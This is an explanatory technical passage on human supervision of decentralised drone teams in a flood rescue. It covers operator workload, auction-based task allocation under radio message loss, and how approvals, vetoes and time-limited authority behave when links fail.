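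Automation bias leads operators to do the opposite and approve every request without checking it. The obedient operator in the MIT comparison did this on purpose. The mission record would have looked excellent because every prompt was answered in about half a second, but the team found fewer targets. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. Records of how long the operator looked and how often they changed something help, but a person can also spend a long time making a bad decision.

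Clare, Cummings and colleagues link automation bias to planners whose reasoning people cannot follow, and say it can lead to complacency and a loss of situational awareness. An operator who has lost track of the mission is effectively out of the loop, even if the rules still require their approval. Suppose the drones over the flood swap roles for ten minutes without involving the operator, and A then asks to make a drop that the operator last saw assigned to C. The operator has to use part of the 20 seconds available for the decision to work out what happened to C and whether somebody has already helped the person on the roof.

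Active work can help people keep track. In the experiment with adjustable goals, the group that could combine goals answered questions about the mission best, without being measurably busier overall. The researchers think managing the goals kept people engaged. Participants in all three groups also found more targets in the mission with changing instructions, perhaps because each new instruction reminded them what they were trying to do.

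### What 100 robots would ask of one person

A simple estimate shows why the OFFSET commanders could not have approved every reassignment. If each of $N$ robots changes its task or role once every $T$ seconds, and each approval takes $s$ seconds of attention, the operator is busy for a fraction

$$U = \frac{N\,s}{T}$$

of the time. The following numbers are illustrative. With 100 robots, one reassignment per robot every ten minutes and 8 seconds per approval, $U = 100 \times 8 / 600 = 1.33$. The team produces ten requests a minute, which need 80 seconds of attention. The operator falls behind by 20 seconds every minute, and the queue keeps growing.

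If a person can sustain being busy at most 70% of the time, one operator with no other duties can supervise 52 such robots. The cooperative MIT operators were busy 44% of the time with all their duties together. If identifying targets, reading messages and similar work alone took that much time, the remaining 26% would cover only 19 robots.

Requests can queue up even when the operator can handle the average load. If requests from 52 robots arrive at random and the operator handles them one at a time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 9 seconds before the operator starts on a request. The decision takes another 8 seconds, so the answer comes after about 17 seconds on average. Answers would often miss a 20-second veto window, even with no delay on the operator link. Real reassignments also come in clusters, because one failure can move several tasks at once. If a partial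 replan reopens 24 tasks and half of them go to different robots, the operator gets 96 seconds of work at once.

A second operator would reduce the load to 40 seconds a minute each, just below the 70% limit, but only if just one of them has to check each request. If half of the reassignments cross from one operator's area to the other's and both have to check them, the total rises to 120 seconds a minute, or 60 seconds each, which leaves no time for anything else.

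Changing from approval to veto saves only the time operators spend answering proposals they accept. Suppose reading a proposal takes 6 of the 8 seconds and answering it takes 2. An operator who objects to 30% of proposals still has to read all ten each minute and answer three, which takes 66 seconds instead of 80. The load falls much further only if the operator stops reading some of them.

### Batching, filtering and explanation

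Designers can reduce the load by combining requests, asking only about the important ones, or making each one easier to judge. The table applies these ideas to the same 100 robots. All the figures are illustrative. When requests are combined, the first change takes the operator 8 seconds and each further one takes 4, because the operator already has the situation in mind.

| Arrangement | Requests per minute | Attention per minute |
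|---|---|---|
| Separate approval of every reassignment | 10 | 80 s |
| The same, with each yes after half a second | 10 | 5 s |
| One batch of ten changes | 1 | 44 s |
| Approval only for the 1 in 20 that lead to an irreversible step | 0.5 | 4 s |
| Every reassignment with an explanation that takes 4 s to read | 10 | 120 s |

The half-second approvals take almost no attention because the operator makes no real decision, so a low workload does not prove that supervision is good.

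Batching reduces interruptions and lets the operator see related changes together. OPS-USERS already batched changes, since several possible schedules could replace one another before the next prompt. When the interval between prompts was longer, the vehicles searched more area under the obedient operator, probably because new tracking and attack tasks reached them later and left more time for searching. But batching hides what happens between prompts. If the relay role passes from A to B and back within a minute, the batch shows no change, although the repeated switching may mean the link is failing. And if the operator can only accept or reject the whole batch, they may accept one bad assignment because the other nine are urgent.

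Filtering by consequence, for instance by asking only before a drop, saves the most time. But someone has to decide in advance which changes matter, and changes that are harmless individually can add up. Three relay swaps in a row might leave the role with the drone that has the least charge, and when it turns back, the operator loses contact with part of the team. A filter can also measure the wrong thing. In the comparison with the obedient operator, the interface signalled a new plan when its predicted score was at least 10% higher than the current plan's, and the experiment with adjustable goals used 5%. Such a threshold selects plans by expected benefit, so it would hide a change that barely improves the score but sends the kit to a different roof.

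Explanation takes time to read, so it is useful only if it shortens the decision or prevents enough mistakes. The MIT interface used coloured shapes to show how much area each schedule would search and how many tasks of each priority it would include. These let operators compare plans quickly but did not show which vehicle would do what. Some participants in the experiment with adjustable goals still found the planner hard to follow. One, who could combine goals freely, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Clare, Cummings and colleagues observed that trust fell when a plan looked illogical to the operator, regardless of its quality.

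A clear explanation can still mislead, because the software builds it from the same data as the plan. If A won the carrier role with the mistaken bid of 11 from the earlier example, the screen would correctly show that A had the highest bid. To catch the error, the operator needs information that did not come from A's calculation, such as a position report from B or the map.

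## What happens to the robots' agreement when messages are lost?

A position report from B can expose a mistake in A's bid only if the report arrives, and it travels over the same radio links as the bids. Choi and colleagues' proof that the auctions settle assumes that working links connect the whole team, either in every round or over each stretch of rounds taken together, and that every message arrives unaltered. According to *CoCoPlan* (2026), obstacles and limited radio range make unrestricted communication unrealistic in real deployments.

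### How radio links fail

Delay is the mildest problem because a late bid only postpones agreement, as long as the robots' scores stay the same. In Lott and Honary's benchmark, messages arrived so quickly that delay hardly mattered, but the robots also faced three kinds of message loss.

With random loss, each copy of a message has the same independent chance of being lost. If that chance is 25%, an announcement to three team-mates reaches all of them only 42% of the time. Repeating a message helps a great deal, because even if half of all messages are lost, the chance of losing ten in a row is about one in a thousand.

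Losses can also come in bursts. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this with a link that switches between a good state, in which messages arrive, and a bad state, in which they don't. A link in the bad state stays there for the next message with probability

$$p_{BB} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,p$$

where $p$ is the long-run share of lost messages and $\rho$ sets how strongly the state persists. Lott and Honary used $\rho = 0.8$. If half of all messages disappear, $p_{BB}$ is 0.9, and ten in a row go missing with probability $0.5 \times 0.9^9$, or about one in five. The average loss is the same as before, but a drone that repeats its bid ten times can no longer count on being heard.

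The third kind is fading, in which the signal weakens with distance and fluctuates at random. At the benchmark's harshest setting, the formula implies that about 30% of messages get through between robots 6 metres apart and practically none at 18 metres. Neighbouring robots started 6 metres apart and the outermost two 18 metres apart, so that pair had no usable direct link until they moved closer.

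If robots keep repeating their bids, random message loss and bursts of loss only delay agreement, although no fixed number of rounds guarantees that the team will finish. Repetition does not help in a partition, where no messages pass between two groups of robots.

### Two carriers and no searcher

Suppose the link between B and C is down from the start of the flood mission. A and B can still reach each other, but C can reach nobody. The table shows the CBAA auction, with bids again in the order carrier, relay, searcher.

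| Round | New bids | A's and B's lists | C's list | Roles claimed after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C bid 9, 8 and 10 for carrier | 9, –, – | 10, –, – | A carrier, C carrier |
| 2 | B bids 6 for relay | 9, 6, – | 10, –, – | A carrier, B relay, C carrier |

The bidding then stops, because every drone holds a role. A and C will both carry a kit to the same person, and no drone will search. A and B have matching lists with no conflict, and C's list, taken alone, is trivially free of conflict too. The winning bids total 25, more than the best possible plan's 20, because the total counts the delivery twice. If the second kit adds nothing, the plan is worth at most 16.

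None of the usual signs that an auction is over reveals the problem. The team reaches the six-round limit with no sign of trouble. With the counter that checks whether any drone still has something to change, C would conclude in round 4 that the auction was over, and A and B would conclude this in round 5. The split team therefore appears to finish sooner than the intact team, which took until round 7. Asynchronous CBBA has a similar weakness. Johnson and colleagues let a robot start work when it has received no relevant messages for longer than the separation time, so a robot with a dead radio would start work too.

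Drones A and B could at least tell from CBBA's timestamps that they have no news from C, and mark their plan as agreed by only two of the three drones.

Lost messages can also leave a task with no robot assigned to it. Suppose the whole team is connected and has settled on its best plan when C's battery runs low. C announces that it is giving up the carrier role and taking over the search, but B misses the part about the carrier role. A and B still list C as carrier with a bid of 10, which neither can beat, so the kit stays where it is. The robots would have more chances to notice the error if they exchanged full lists every round. When robots send only changed entries, as they do in Lott and Honary's versions of CBAA and asynchronous CBBA, the error can last until another message about the same task exposes it.

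In *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments*, Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018) ran the algorithm on an emulator of a drone radio network. They found that it could assign one task to several drones or leave tasks unassigned, and that it deviated further from its theoretical behaviour as the number of drones and tasks grew.

### When the link comes back

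If B and C regain contact before either kit has fallen, CBAA repairs the plan in four rounds. C's bid of 10 reaches B in the first round and A in the second, so A gives up the delivery. In the third round A outbids B for the relay role, and in the fourth B becomes the searcher. The team now has its best plan, although A has flown part of the way unnecessarily.

Asynchronous CBBA reaches the same result for the delivery through its rules for conflicting claims. B replaces A's bid with C's and forwards the update, and A drops its claim. When C hears that A claims the delivery with a bid of only 9, it keeps its own claim and rebroadcasts it with a new timestamp to confirm that the bid is still active. A robot that loses a task also releases the later tasks in its bundle, so two groups that have planned separately for a long time may reassign many tasks when they meet.

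The repaired plan can still be poor if the bids behind it are out of date. After some minutes out of contact, A may be hovering near the roof while C is still flying into a headwind. But C's bid of 10, made at the start of the mission, still beats A's 9, so the delivery goes to the drone that is further away. The drones can avoid this by recalculating their scores before they compare them.

Contact may also return very late. A and C are flying to the same roof, so they may come within radio range of each other only as they approach it. In *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010) expect vehicles to resolve such a conflict once they are in range, but warn that the vehicles may replan too slowly and could collide. Suppose the radios reach 200 metres and the drones approach from opposite sides, each at 10 metres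 a second. They make contact when each is 100 metres from the roof, ten seconds before arriving. They would have several chances to resolve the conflict if they replanned every two seconds, as in Ponda and colleagues' simulation, but might have none if they replanned every 15 seconds.

Once C has dropped its kit, a new auction no longer helps. A must receive confirmation that the delivery is done, or it may make the trip anyway. C should keep a record of its drop and resend it after every reconnection, because a message sent only at the time of the drop may not be received. If A and C have both dropped their kits before contact returns, their lists can soon match again without showing that the delivery was made twice.

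### Six methods under message loss

Lott and Honary measured the effects of such errors. In each simulated mission, four robots had to visit ten known places on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. The core experiment used 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions: perfect communication and eight levels of each of the three kinds of loss. Three of the six methods needed separate settings to minimise the team's total travel and to minimise the longest route of any robot, which made nine versions in all. Each version ran 12,500 times, for a total of 112,500 runs.

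The methods included CBAA, asynchronous CBBA and HIPC. In HIPC, each robot drafts a plan for the whole team. In a fourth method, Performance Impact (PI), robots compare how much each task adds to a route. In the decentralised genetic algorithm (DGA), each robot keeps a set of complete team plans, improves them by recombination and random change, and exchanges routes with the others. The sixth is a distributed version of the Hungarian method, which treats each robot as several copies so that it can take several tasks.

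In a separate static test, Lott and Honary checked whether the robots could agree on a complete plan before any of them moved. They left out CBAA, which assigns only one task at a time. The table compares perfect communication with 50% random message loss, in 100 attempts each. A plan counts as stable if, once agreed, it stayed unchanged throughout the checking period.

| Method | Complete and conflict-free, no loss | Stable, no loss | Complete and conflict-free, 50% loss | Stable, 50% loss |
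|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous CBBA | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| PI | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| DGA | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distributed Hungarian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Asynchronous CBBA and PI often reached a complete plan and then lost it again. They also used much more computing time. The median for asynchronous CBBA rose from 87 to 619 milliseconds, partly because many attempts ran to the limit of 500 rounds. DGA usually failed earlier. A robot could adopt a team-mate's plan only after every fragment had arrived. If a plan came in four fragments, for example, and half of all messages were lost, a complete copy would arrive only once in 16 attempts.

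The Hungarian method scored perfectly because all four robots stood still and knew every target and starting position. Each robot could therefore compute the same plan without sending any allocation messages, so losing half of the messages made no difference. HIPC did exchange messages, but it also planned for the whole team from this shared data, so it depended on messages much less than an auction does. The result shows that shared information is useful more than it shows that the methods can cope with losing it.

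Once the robots were moving, they had to learn each other's positions and completed visits from messages that could be lost. When the goal was to minimize the longest route any robot travelled, the Hungarian method averaged 1.7 duplicate visits per mission across the conditions with message loss, compared with about 1.35 for HIPC and DGA. It still sent the fewest messages of the six methods and came a close second on route length.

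Travel rose only moderately with the best methods. Under DGA, the longest route grew from 21.9 steps without loss to 24.4 at 40% random loss, an increase of 11%. Under the Hungarian method, it grew from 22.1 to 24.9. PI did much worse on total travel, which rose from 62.5 steps to an average of 105.9 across the conditions with loss. Its robots made 3.4 duplicate visits per mission, with only ten targets to visit.

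In the missions, the longest route travelled by any one robot was therefore shortest on average with DGA, even though DGA almost never produced an agreed plan in the static test at 50% loss. Both results are possible because a moving robot needs only its next target, and the robots no longer have to agree on targets that the team knows are done. They can finish the work without ever holding the same complete plan. This suits a search, but an operator who wants to approve a settled plan before the robots leave would rarely have received one from three of the five methods.

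These rankings may not carry over to other systems. Lott and Honary say that in an earlier benchmark by Nayak and colleagues, which tested five methods under the same three kinds of message loss, asynchronous CBBA generally did best on the length of the longest route. In the new benchmark it came fifth of six. Lott and Honary attribute the difference to the larger set of methods and a different way of running the missions. The added methods cannot be the whole explanation, because CBAA and HIPC were in both benchmarks and beat asynchronous CBBA in the new one.

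The missions were also easier than those in a flood. The robots were identical, the grid had no obstacles and the targets were known from the start. No human supervised the robots, and computing time did not slow them down. Collision-avoidance messages were delayed but never lost, whereas a real radio failure could block them just as two carriers converge on one roof. A mission ended only when the robots had visited every target, so the benchmark could measure duplicate visits but not tasks left undone.

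### Long bundles and old claims

The number of tasks a robot claims in advance affects how much damage lost messages do. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) let robots hold at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 future tasks. They tested the task-allocation algorithms asynchronous CBBA, PI and HIPC on 300 layouts with ten targets, first with perfect communication and then with 25% random message loss.

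With perfect communication, the longest bundles gave the lowest total travel for all three methods, since a robot could visit nearby targets one after another. They also lengthened the longest route, because fewer robots did most of the tasks. When messages were lost, the bundle limit that gave the lowest total travel fell from 12 tasks to 2 for asynchronous CBBA and PI. The table shows how much worse the results would be if the limit stayed at 12.

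| Method | Best limit for total travel, no loss | Best limit, 25% loss | Extra total travel if the limit stays at 12 | Increase in the longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous CBBA | 12 | 2 | 14.4% | 30.0% |
| PI | 12 | 2 | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| HIPC | 12 | 12 | None | None |

Lott and Honary think that lost messages leave more outdated claims unresolved when bundles are long. If a drone claims 12 roofs and then misses the messages that others have searched six of them, it will plan its route around all 12. HIPC may be less affected because each robot works out part of the division of work for itself. This explanation fits the results, but Lott and Honary did not count outdated claims directly. They also tested only one level of random loss, without bursts or partitions, and their checks with 5 and 20 targets covered only 25 layouts each.

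Engineers who tune a team on a perfect network may therefore choose the wrong setting for a bad one. Shorter bundles make oversight harder, though, because the operator can see only two tasks ahead if each robot commits to only two at a time.

### When doing a task twice does harm

Every duplicate visit in the benchmark only added travel. Sending a second drone to photograph a roof also wastes some travel, but it may spot someone the first one missed. Delivering a second rescue kit to the same roof, however, may deprive someone else who needs it. Designers should therefore consider whether repeating each task would waste effort or do harm.

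The distinction matters because a robot cannot avoid both duplicates and gaps when it loses contact with another. Since A cannot tell a crash from a lost link, it must act the same way in both cases. If it takes over the delivery, it may duplicate C's work. If it waits, the person on the roof may get nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that C will still deliver, $V$ the value of the delivery and $H$ the harm done by a duplicate. Taking over is worthwhile if

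$$(1-q)\,V > q\,H, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q < \frac{V}{V+H}.$$

Suppose that $V$ is 10. If the task is to photograph a roof and a wasted flight costs 1, A should take over only when the probability that C is still on its way is below 91%. If the task is to drop a kit and a wasted kit costs 40, that probability must be below 20%. After the same silence, A might therefore be right to take over a search but not a drop. A can get better evidence by checking the roof for a kit before releasing its own, although C might still arrive a minute later.

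Another way to prevent duplicates is to restrict who may do the task. Ponda and colleagues describe two versions, both run by a mission control centre. In the first, the centre divides the entire task list among the robots at every replan, giving each task to the closest suitable one. In the second, it tells only the closest suitable robot about each new task, and the robots in each connected group then hold an auction over the tasks their members have received. Both versions guarantee a conflict-free allocation, and the second needs far less communication. But both make the team depend partly on a centre with up-to-date information about the robots again, and they make gaps more likely. If C alone knows about the stranded person and then crashes, A and B have no reason to go there.

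The flood team could instead use a majority rule, under which a drone may drop a kit only after more than half of the team, including itself, has recorded its claim to that delivery. Two separate groups cannot both contain a majority, so A could drop its kit with B's confirmation while C had to keep its own. Any two majorities share at least one drone, which can block the second claim. If the link failed just after C had registered its claim with B, for example, B would have that claim on record and could reject A's. The drawbacks are that no drone may drop a kit if all the links fail, and that a drone that crashes after registering its claim blocks the delivery until someone clears the claim.

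A team can also try to prevent partitions. *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning* (Ponda, 2010) extends CBBA to predict breaks in the network and create relay tasks that prevent or repair them. *Real-time dynamic planning to maintain network connectivity* (Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) reports flight tests of relay planning with three drones whose observation tasks lay beyond the radio range of their base. The drones could plan relays in real time, and the mission went better than with ordinary CBBA. But every relay takes a drone away from other work, which in a team of three may leave none to search.

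*CoCoPlan* describes a planner that plans when robots communicate, so they don't need a constant connection. It supports teams of up to 100 robots, and the experiments included real robots in an office and in a disaster-response scenario. If a team works out of contact between communications, each robot must receive its assignment of irreversible actions before it leaves.

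## What happens to approval and veto when the operator is cut off?

When a drone leaves with an assignment, it also carries the operator's last decision about it. If the operator approved C's drop before the operator link failed, C still has that approval when it reaches the roof. The operator may have changed their mind since then, but a veto can't reach any drone while the link is down. The drones may still agree fully with one another during this time.

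### Why a stop order leaves doubt

Suppose the operator orders C to stop and gets no reply. Either the order got lost and C is still on its way, or C has stopped and its acknowledgement got lost. If each message has a 25% chance of getting lost, the operator will get no acknowledgement about 44% of the time, and in 43% of those cases C will have stopped. The operator can repeat the order, with C acknowledging every copy it receives. After five attempts without a reply, the chance that C received at least one copy is 94% if the losses are independent. If the link is down altogether, the chance is zero, but the operator's screen looks the same.

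If C sends an acknowledgement only after locking its release mechanism, an operator who receives it knows that C won't drop the kit. C cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, but it doesn't need to if it only has to keep the kit on board. Coordination is harder when each side should act only if the other does. Suppose a helicopter crew could lift the person off the roof. The helicopter may approach only if C has left, but C should leave only if the helicopter is coming, because otherwise the person gets no help.

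Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals on separate hills who will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will. No exchange of messages can make them sure, even if the messenger happens to get through every time.

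To prove this, suppose that some number of messages is enough for a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan must never let one general attack alone, so the other has to attack too, even if the last message is lost. One fewer message would therefore be enough. The same reasoning applies to each remaining message, so zero messages would be enough. But if no message arrives, the second general doesn't know about the plan, and a joint attack is impossible. No number of messages is therefore enough.

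Halpern and Moses explain the result through what each side knows. In their model, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to that processor. For a group, they write $E\varphi$ if everyone knows the fact $\varphi$, $E^2\varphi$ if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

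A joint action of this kind requires common knowledge, but each message adds at most one level of knowledge. When the stop order arrives, C knows about it. When C's acknowledgement arrives, the operator knows that C knows. But C doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if the operator sends a third message to confirm it, the operator won't know whether that message arrived.

The result rules out certainty, so an operator who can accept a small risk may still rely on repeated messages. The operator can also give every drone a rule before launch. Halpern and Moses point out that members of a community can share common knowledge without exchanging messages, as licensed drivers do about red lights. In a computer network, the equivalent is information that every processor has from the start. If every drone carries the rule "no drops after 14:10", the helicopter crew can rely on it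 after that time without hearing from C, as long as C's clock and software work.

### Acting on an old decision or waiting

While the link is down, C also has to choose between acting on a decision that may be out of date and waiting for a newer one. Databases face a similar choice. Under the CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, no system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Consistency means that every read returns the latest value, and availability means that every working computer eventually answers every request. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even when the network loses messages between computers.

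The proof uses two computers that have lost contact. Someone stores a new value on the first, and someone else then requests the value from the second. The second computer has no way to detect the change, so it can either return the old value or wait for an update, in which case it may never answer.

In the flood, the value is the operator's latest decision about the drop. The operator changes it from yes to no at the ground station, while C, hovering over the roof, still has the old yes in its memory.

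The analogy with databases is loose, however. A shop's website can show an outdated stock figure and correct it later, but C cannot take back a kit it has dropped. Waiting is also a bigger problem for C, because hovering uses up its battery. C does have options that an isolated database lacks, such as checking the roof with its camera or climbing until it regains contact. Under the theorem, only the latest value counts as correct, but an operator can decide in advance that an approval stays valid for ten minutes. C may then act on it during that time, whatever the operator has decided since.

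The team doesn't have to make the same choice for every role. A searcher can keep following its old instructions while a carrier waits.

### Consent, refusal or a time limit

A robot can treat silence from the operator as consent, as refusal, or as authority that lasts until a set time. Suppose the operator approves C's drop at 14:00, the link fails at 14:02 and C reaches the roof at 14:08. A boat may have picked up the person at 14:05, in which case the operator would have vetoed the drop. C has no camera view of the roof, so it must decide using only its rule for interpreting silence.

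| Meaning of silence | If the person is still there | If the boat has taken the person away |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person gets the kit at 14:08 | C wastes the kit |
| Refusal | The person gets no kit | C keeps the kit |
| Authority until 14:05 | The person gets no kit | C keeps the kit |
| Authority until 14:10 | The person gets the kit at 14:08 | C wastes the kit |

A veto rule treats silence as consent, so C cannot tell whether the operator agrees, is asleep, or sent a veto that got lost. Under a strict approval rule, designers still have to decide whether an approval that arrived before the link failed remains valid.

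Time-limited authority is permission that lapses at a stated time unless a person renews it. It gives C no better information about the roof, and with a limit of 14:10 C still wastes the kit, as it does when silence means consent. Its advantage is that the operator knows when the permission ends, whereas if silence means consent, C might release the kit at any time until its battery runs low. With a limit of 14:10 and clocks that differ by at most two seconds, the operator knows that C will not release anything after 14:10:02. After a few more seconds for the kit to fall, the helicopter can approach without any message from C.

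How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the situation changes and how much harm an outdated approval could do. Let $V$ be the value of a drop that the operator still wants, $H$ the harm of one they no longer want, and $\lambda$ the rate at which approvals become outdated. After a silence of length $\tau$, the approval is still right with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so acting on it is worthwhile if

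$$\tau < \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{H}\right).$$

If approvals stay right for 30 minutes on average, and $V$ is 10 and $H$ is 40, C should stop relying on its approval after 6.7 minutes. For photographing a roof, where $H$ for an unwanted flight is only 1, the limit would be about 72 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they show why tasks shouldn't all have the same expiry time.

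Treating silence as refusal also requires a time limit after which C counts a gap between messages as silence. Suppose the ground station sends a signal every second and 25% of the signals are lost. If C treats five missing signals in a row as a lost link, independent losses would cause a false alarm in about one ten-minute mission in three. With a limit of ten signals, this would happen in fewer than one mission in 2,000. But if losses come in bursts, as in the model with $\rho = 0.8$ from the previous section, the ten-signal limit would produce about five alarms per mission. Engineers who set the limit using only the average loss could therefore build a carrier that keeps abandoning its delivery.

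Who renews the authority also matters. If the ground station renews it automatically, each renewal shows that the radio and the software work, but the operator may have left the room. If a person has to press a button, renewing takes time from the operator's other work. Renewing authority for 100 robots once a minute, at two seconds each, would take 200 seconds of work every minute. The operator could renew authority for a whole group at once, or individually only for robots about to take an irreversible step.

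*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses renewable control in a simulated surveillance mission with up to 16 robots, 6 human operators and 112 tasks. An operator's control of a robot starts only after the robot has accepted the command and completed a handover. Control ends when its lease, a fixed period, runs out, unless a new command renews it. Messages also expire, after 24 seconds on the links between humans and robots.

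In this benchmark, however, a robot whose lease expires carries on with its task unsupervised. A drone flies at 25 metres a second under human control and at 18 when working alone. Human control makes the robots faster and less likely to break down, but they don't need permission to act. In the flood, an expired approval would have to lock the release mechanism, although it could be timed the same way.

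The robots learn by trial and error when to use limited radio capacity to ask an operator for information. In one example, a robot plans a difficult task expecting a certain operator to help. When no help comes, it asks and learns that the operator is busy with another robot, so it switches to a task it can do alone. The drones over the flood could use the same approach and let a carrier without contact take over some of the search.

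Yuan and colleagues measured the value of completed tasks, with deductions for lateness. Their method beat the strongest alternative by about 10 percentage points in the largest missions but came second in the smallest. Robots that could not query the operators scored lower, and their disadvantage grew as communication got worse. The operators were simulated. The reward favoured finishing tasks on time and had no penalty for acting without a human's agreement, so the experiment cannot show whether robots trained this way would respect a refusal.

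### A veto that reaches only some drones

If the operator broadcasts a veto once to all three drones and each copy has a 25% chance of getting lost, there is a 56% chance that some drones receive it and others don't. This can be worse than a veto that nobody receives. Suppose the operator bars C from the carrier role because its release mechanism looks damaged. A and B receive the veto but C doesn't, and the link between B and C has just failed. If A and B respond with a new auction for all roles, A becomes the carrier with 9 and B the relay with 6. C is still flying towards the roof, so the veto leads to two drops instead of none. If A and B instead repair the old plan, A stays the relay and B the searcher, since a drone that already has a role doesn't bid. C still makes the drop that the operator forbade, but no other drone makes one.

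The team can avoid the second drop by separating the veto from the search for a replacement. Any drone that receives a veto obeys it immediately and repeats it to its neighbours until they acknowledge it. No other drone may take over the role until C's approval has expired or C confirms that it has stopped. If C hasn't confirmed and its approval runs until 14:10, A can set off before then but must not release its kit until shortly afterwards. The person on the roof may have to wait longer, which is a reason to make approvals for drops expire quickly.

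Old approvals can also arrive late. Suppose the operator approves the drop at 14:00 and vetoes it at 14:03, but a slow relay delivers the approval to C at 14:04, after the veto has arrived. If C follows whichever message arrived last, it will drop the kit. The ground station should therefore number the operator's decisions, and the drones should follow the highest-numbered one. With two operators, the numbers have to come from a shared count, or each operator's decisions might accidentally override the other's.

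### When stopping is dangerous

A stop order may not be the safe choice when in doubt, because a drone cannot simply switch off in the air. Drones usually have a preset routine for a lost control link, such as hovering, landing or returning to base. The drawbacks of each routine depend on the drone's role.

| Response to a lost link | Carrier | Relay | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | May make an unwanted drop | Keeps the others connected | May search the wrong area |
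| Hover | Uses charge but can still deliver | Keeps the others connected while its charge lasts | Stops searching |
| Return to the last point with contact | Delivers later but may get an answer | May cut off drones further out | Loses some time |
| Return to base | Leaves the person without a kit | Cuts off drones further out | Ends its search |
| Land immediately | May lose the kit in the water | Probably ends the relay | May be lost itself |

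For this reason, a single stop command for the whole team would be a poor design. The operator needs at least two commands, one to lock the release mechanism while the drone keeps flying and one to take the drone out of the mission. The lock can take effect immediately, whatever the drone's role. Before a drone acting as a relay is taken out of the mission, the software should check which other drones would lose contact.

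Lost-link routines can also interact. If A, B and C all reach the operator through one ground antenna and it fails, all three lose contact at once. If they all return to base, the search stops, although nothing is wrong with any of them. If only the relay loses contact and flies home, the drones that connect through it lose contact next and may follow. A better rule would keep the relay in place until the others have come back within range, as long as its battery allows.

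A drone should also check whether it is really cut off. C may have lost its direct link to the operator while B still has one, in which case B can pass on C's request. If a drone is still cut off after such checks, legal requirements for lost links may also apply, which a later section covers.

### When a role change cuts the operator off

The robots can break the operator link by reassigning roles. Suppose the operator can reach the flooded district only through the drone that holds the relay position. At first, drone A is the relay, B is the searcher and C is the carrier. C then gives up the delivery because its battery is low, and a new auction for all roles makes A the carrier, B the relay and C the searcher.

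A leaves the relay position with its kit, and B needs three minutes to get there. During those minutes, the operator can't reach any of the drones, even though none has failed and they can still communicate with each other. If A is two minutes from the roof, it arrives a minute before it can ask for approval. Under a veto rule, A would announce its drop, wait 20 seconds and release the kit without the operator knowing that A had become the carrier.

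The auction scores don't reflect this because they measure how well each drone suits each role, not whether the operator stays connected. Making B the carrier and C the searcher while A stays the relay would give the same total score and keep the operator connected throughout. The auction doesn't produce this plan because A outbids B for the carrier role by 9 to 8.

A hard constraint would solve the problem. The relay may not leave until its replacement is in position and has exchanged a message with the operator. Under this rule, the team can either choose the plan that leaves A in place or accept a three-minute delay.

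### Planning when to be in contact

Engineers can try to keep the operator connected all the time, for instance by moving the robots as a connected group, placing some of them as relays, or having them drop small radios as they advance. They can also accept that robots will be out of contact and plan when they will regain it. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach for robots and operators exploring buildings and caves with short-range radio. The robots meet in pairs at planned times and places, exchange what they have learned, and decide whether one of them needs to report to the operator.

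Each pair sets its next meeting so that one robot can still reach the operator in time:

$$t^{+} + T^{\text{nav}}(p^{+}, p_h) \le T_h + \chi$$

Here $t^{+}$ and $p^{+}$ are the time and place of the next meeting, $T^{\text{nav}}$ is the travel time from there to the operator's position $p_h$, and $T_h$ is the longest delay allowed. Every robot's information up to time $\chi$ is already certain to reach the operator. When a proposed meeting breaks the condition, the robots remove tasks from their plan until the condition holds. Tian and colleagues prove that under this scheme no information takes longer than $T_h$ to reach the operator.

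In a simulated building complex with one operator, four robots and a limit of 120 seconds, the longest delay was 118 seconds. The robots finished the map in 585 seconds, with 23 meetings between robots and seven visits to the operator.

The proven limit applies to information travelling to the operator, not to a veto, which travels from the operator to the robots. With seven visits in 585 seconds, an operator who thinks of an objection just after a robot leaves would typically wait more than a minute for the next visit. The visiting robot would then have to pass the veto on at its later meetings with other robots. A 20-second veto window would be too short to be useful in such a team. Approval works better because the robot can go to the operator to get it. In MoRoCo, a robot that needs human confirmation can plan an earlier visit, and the request stays open until the robot receives the answer.

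An operator who needs to watch an action live can ask the robots to form a chain that keeps a continuous link to one of them. In a simulated office, the two teams took an average of 38 seconds to switch from exploring to a chain. Each chain used two or three of a team's four robots. A chain would also let an operator watch a drop live, but in the flood it would probably take the searcher away from its work.

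If a robot misses a meeting, its partner waits for a set time, then treats it as failed and plans around it. The partner can't distinguish a failed robot from one that is late because it was waiting for an operator's answer, so the waiting time has to allow for operator delays as well as robot delays.

In Tian and colleagues' system, news of the operator's move may not reach robots that have split off for another job. The system therefore postpones the move until all the robots have rejoined, which limits the operator's freedom to move but protects the operator's later control.

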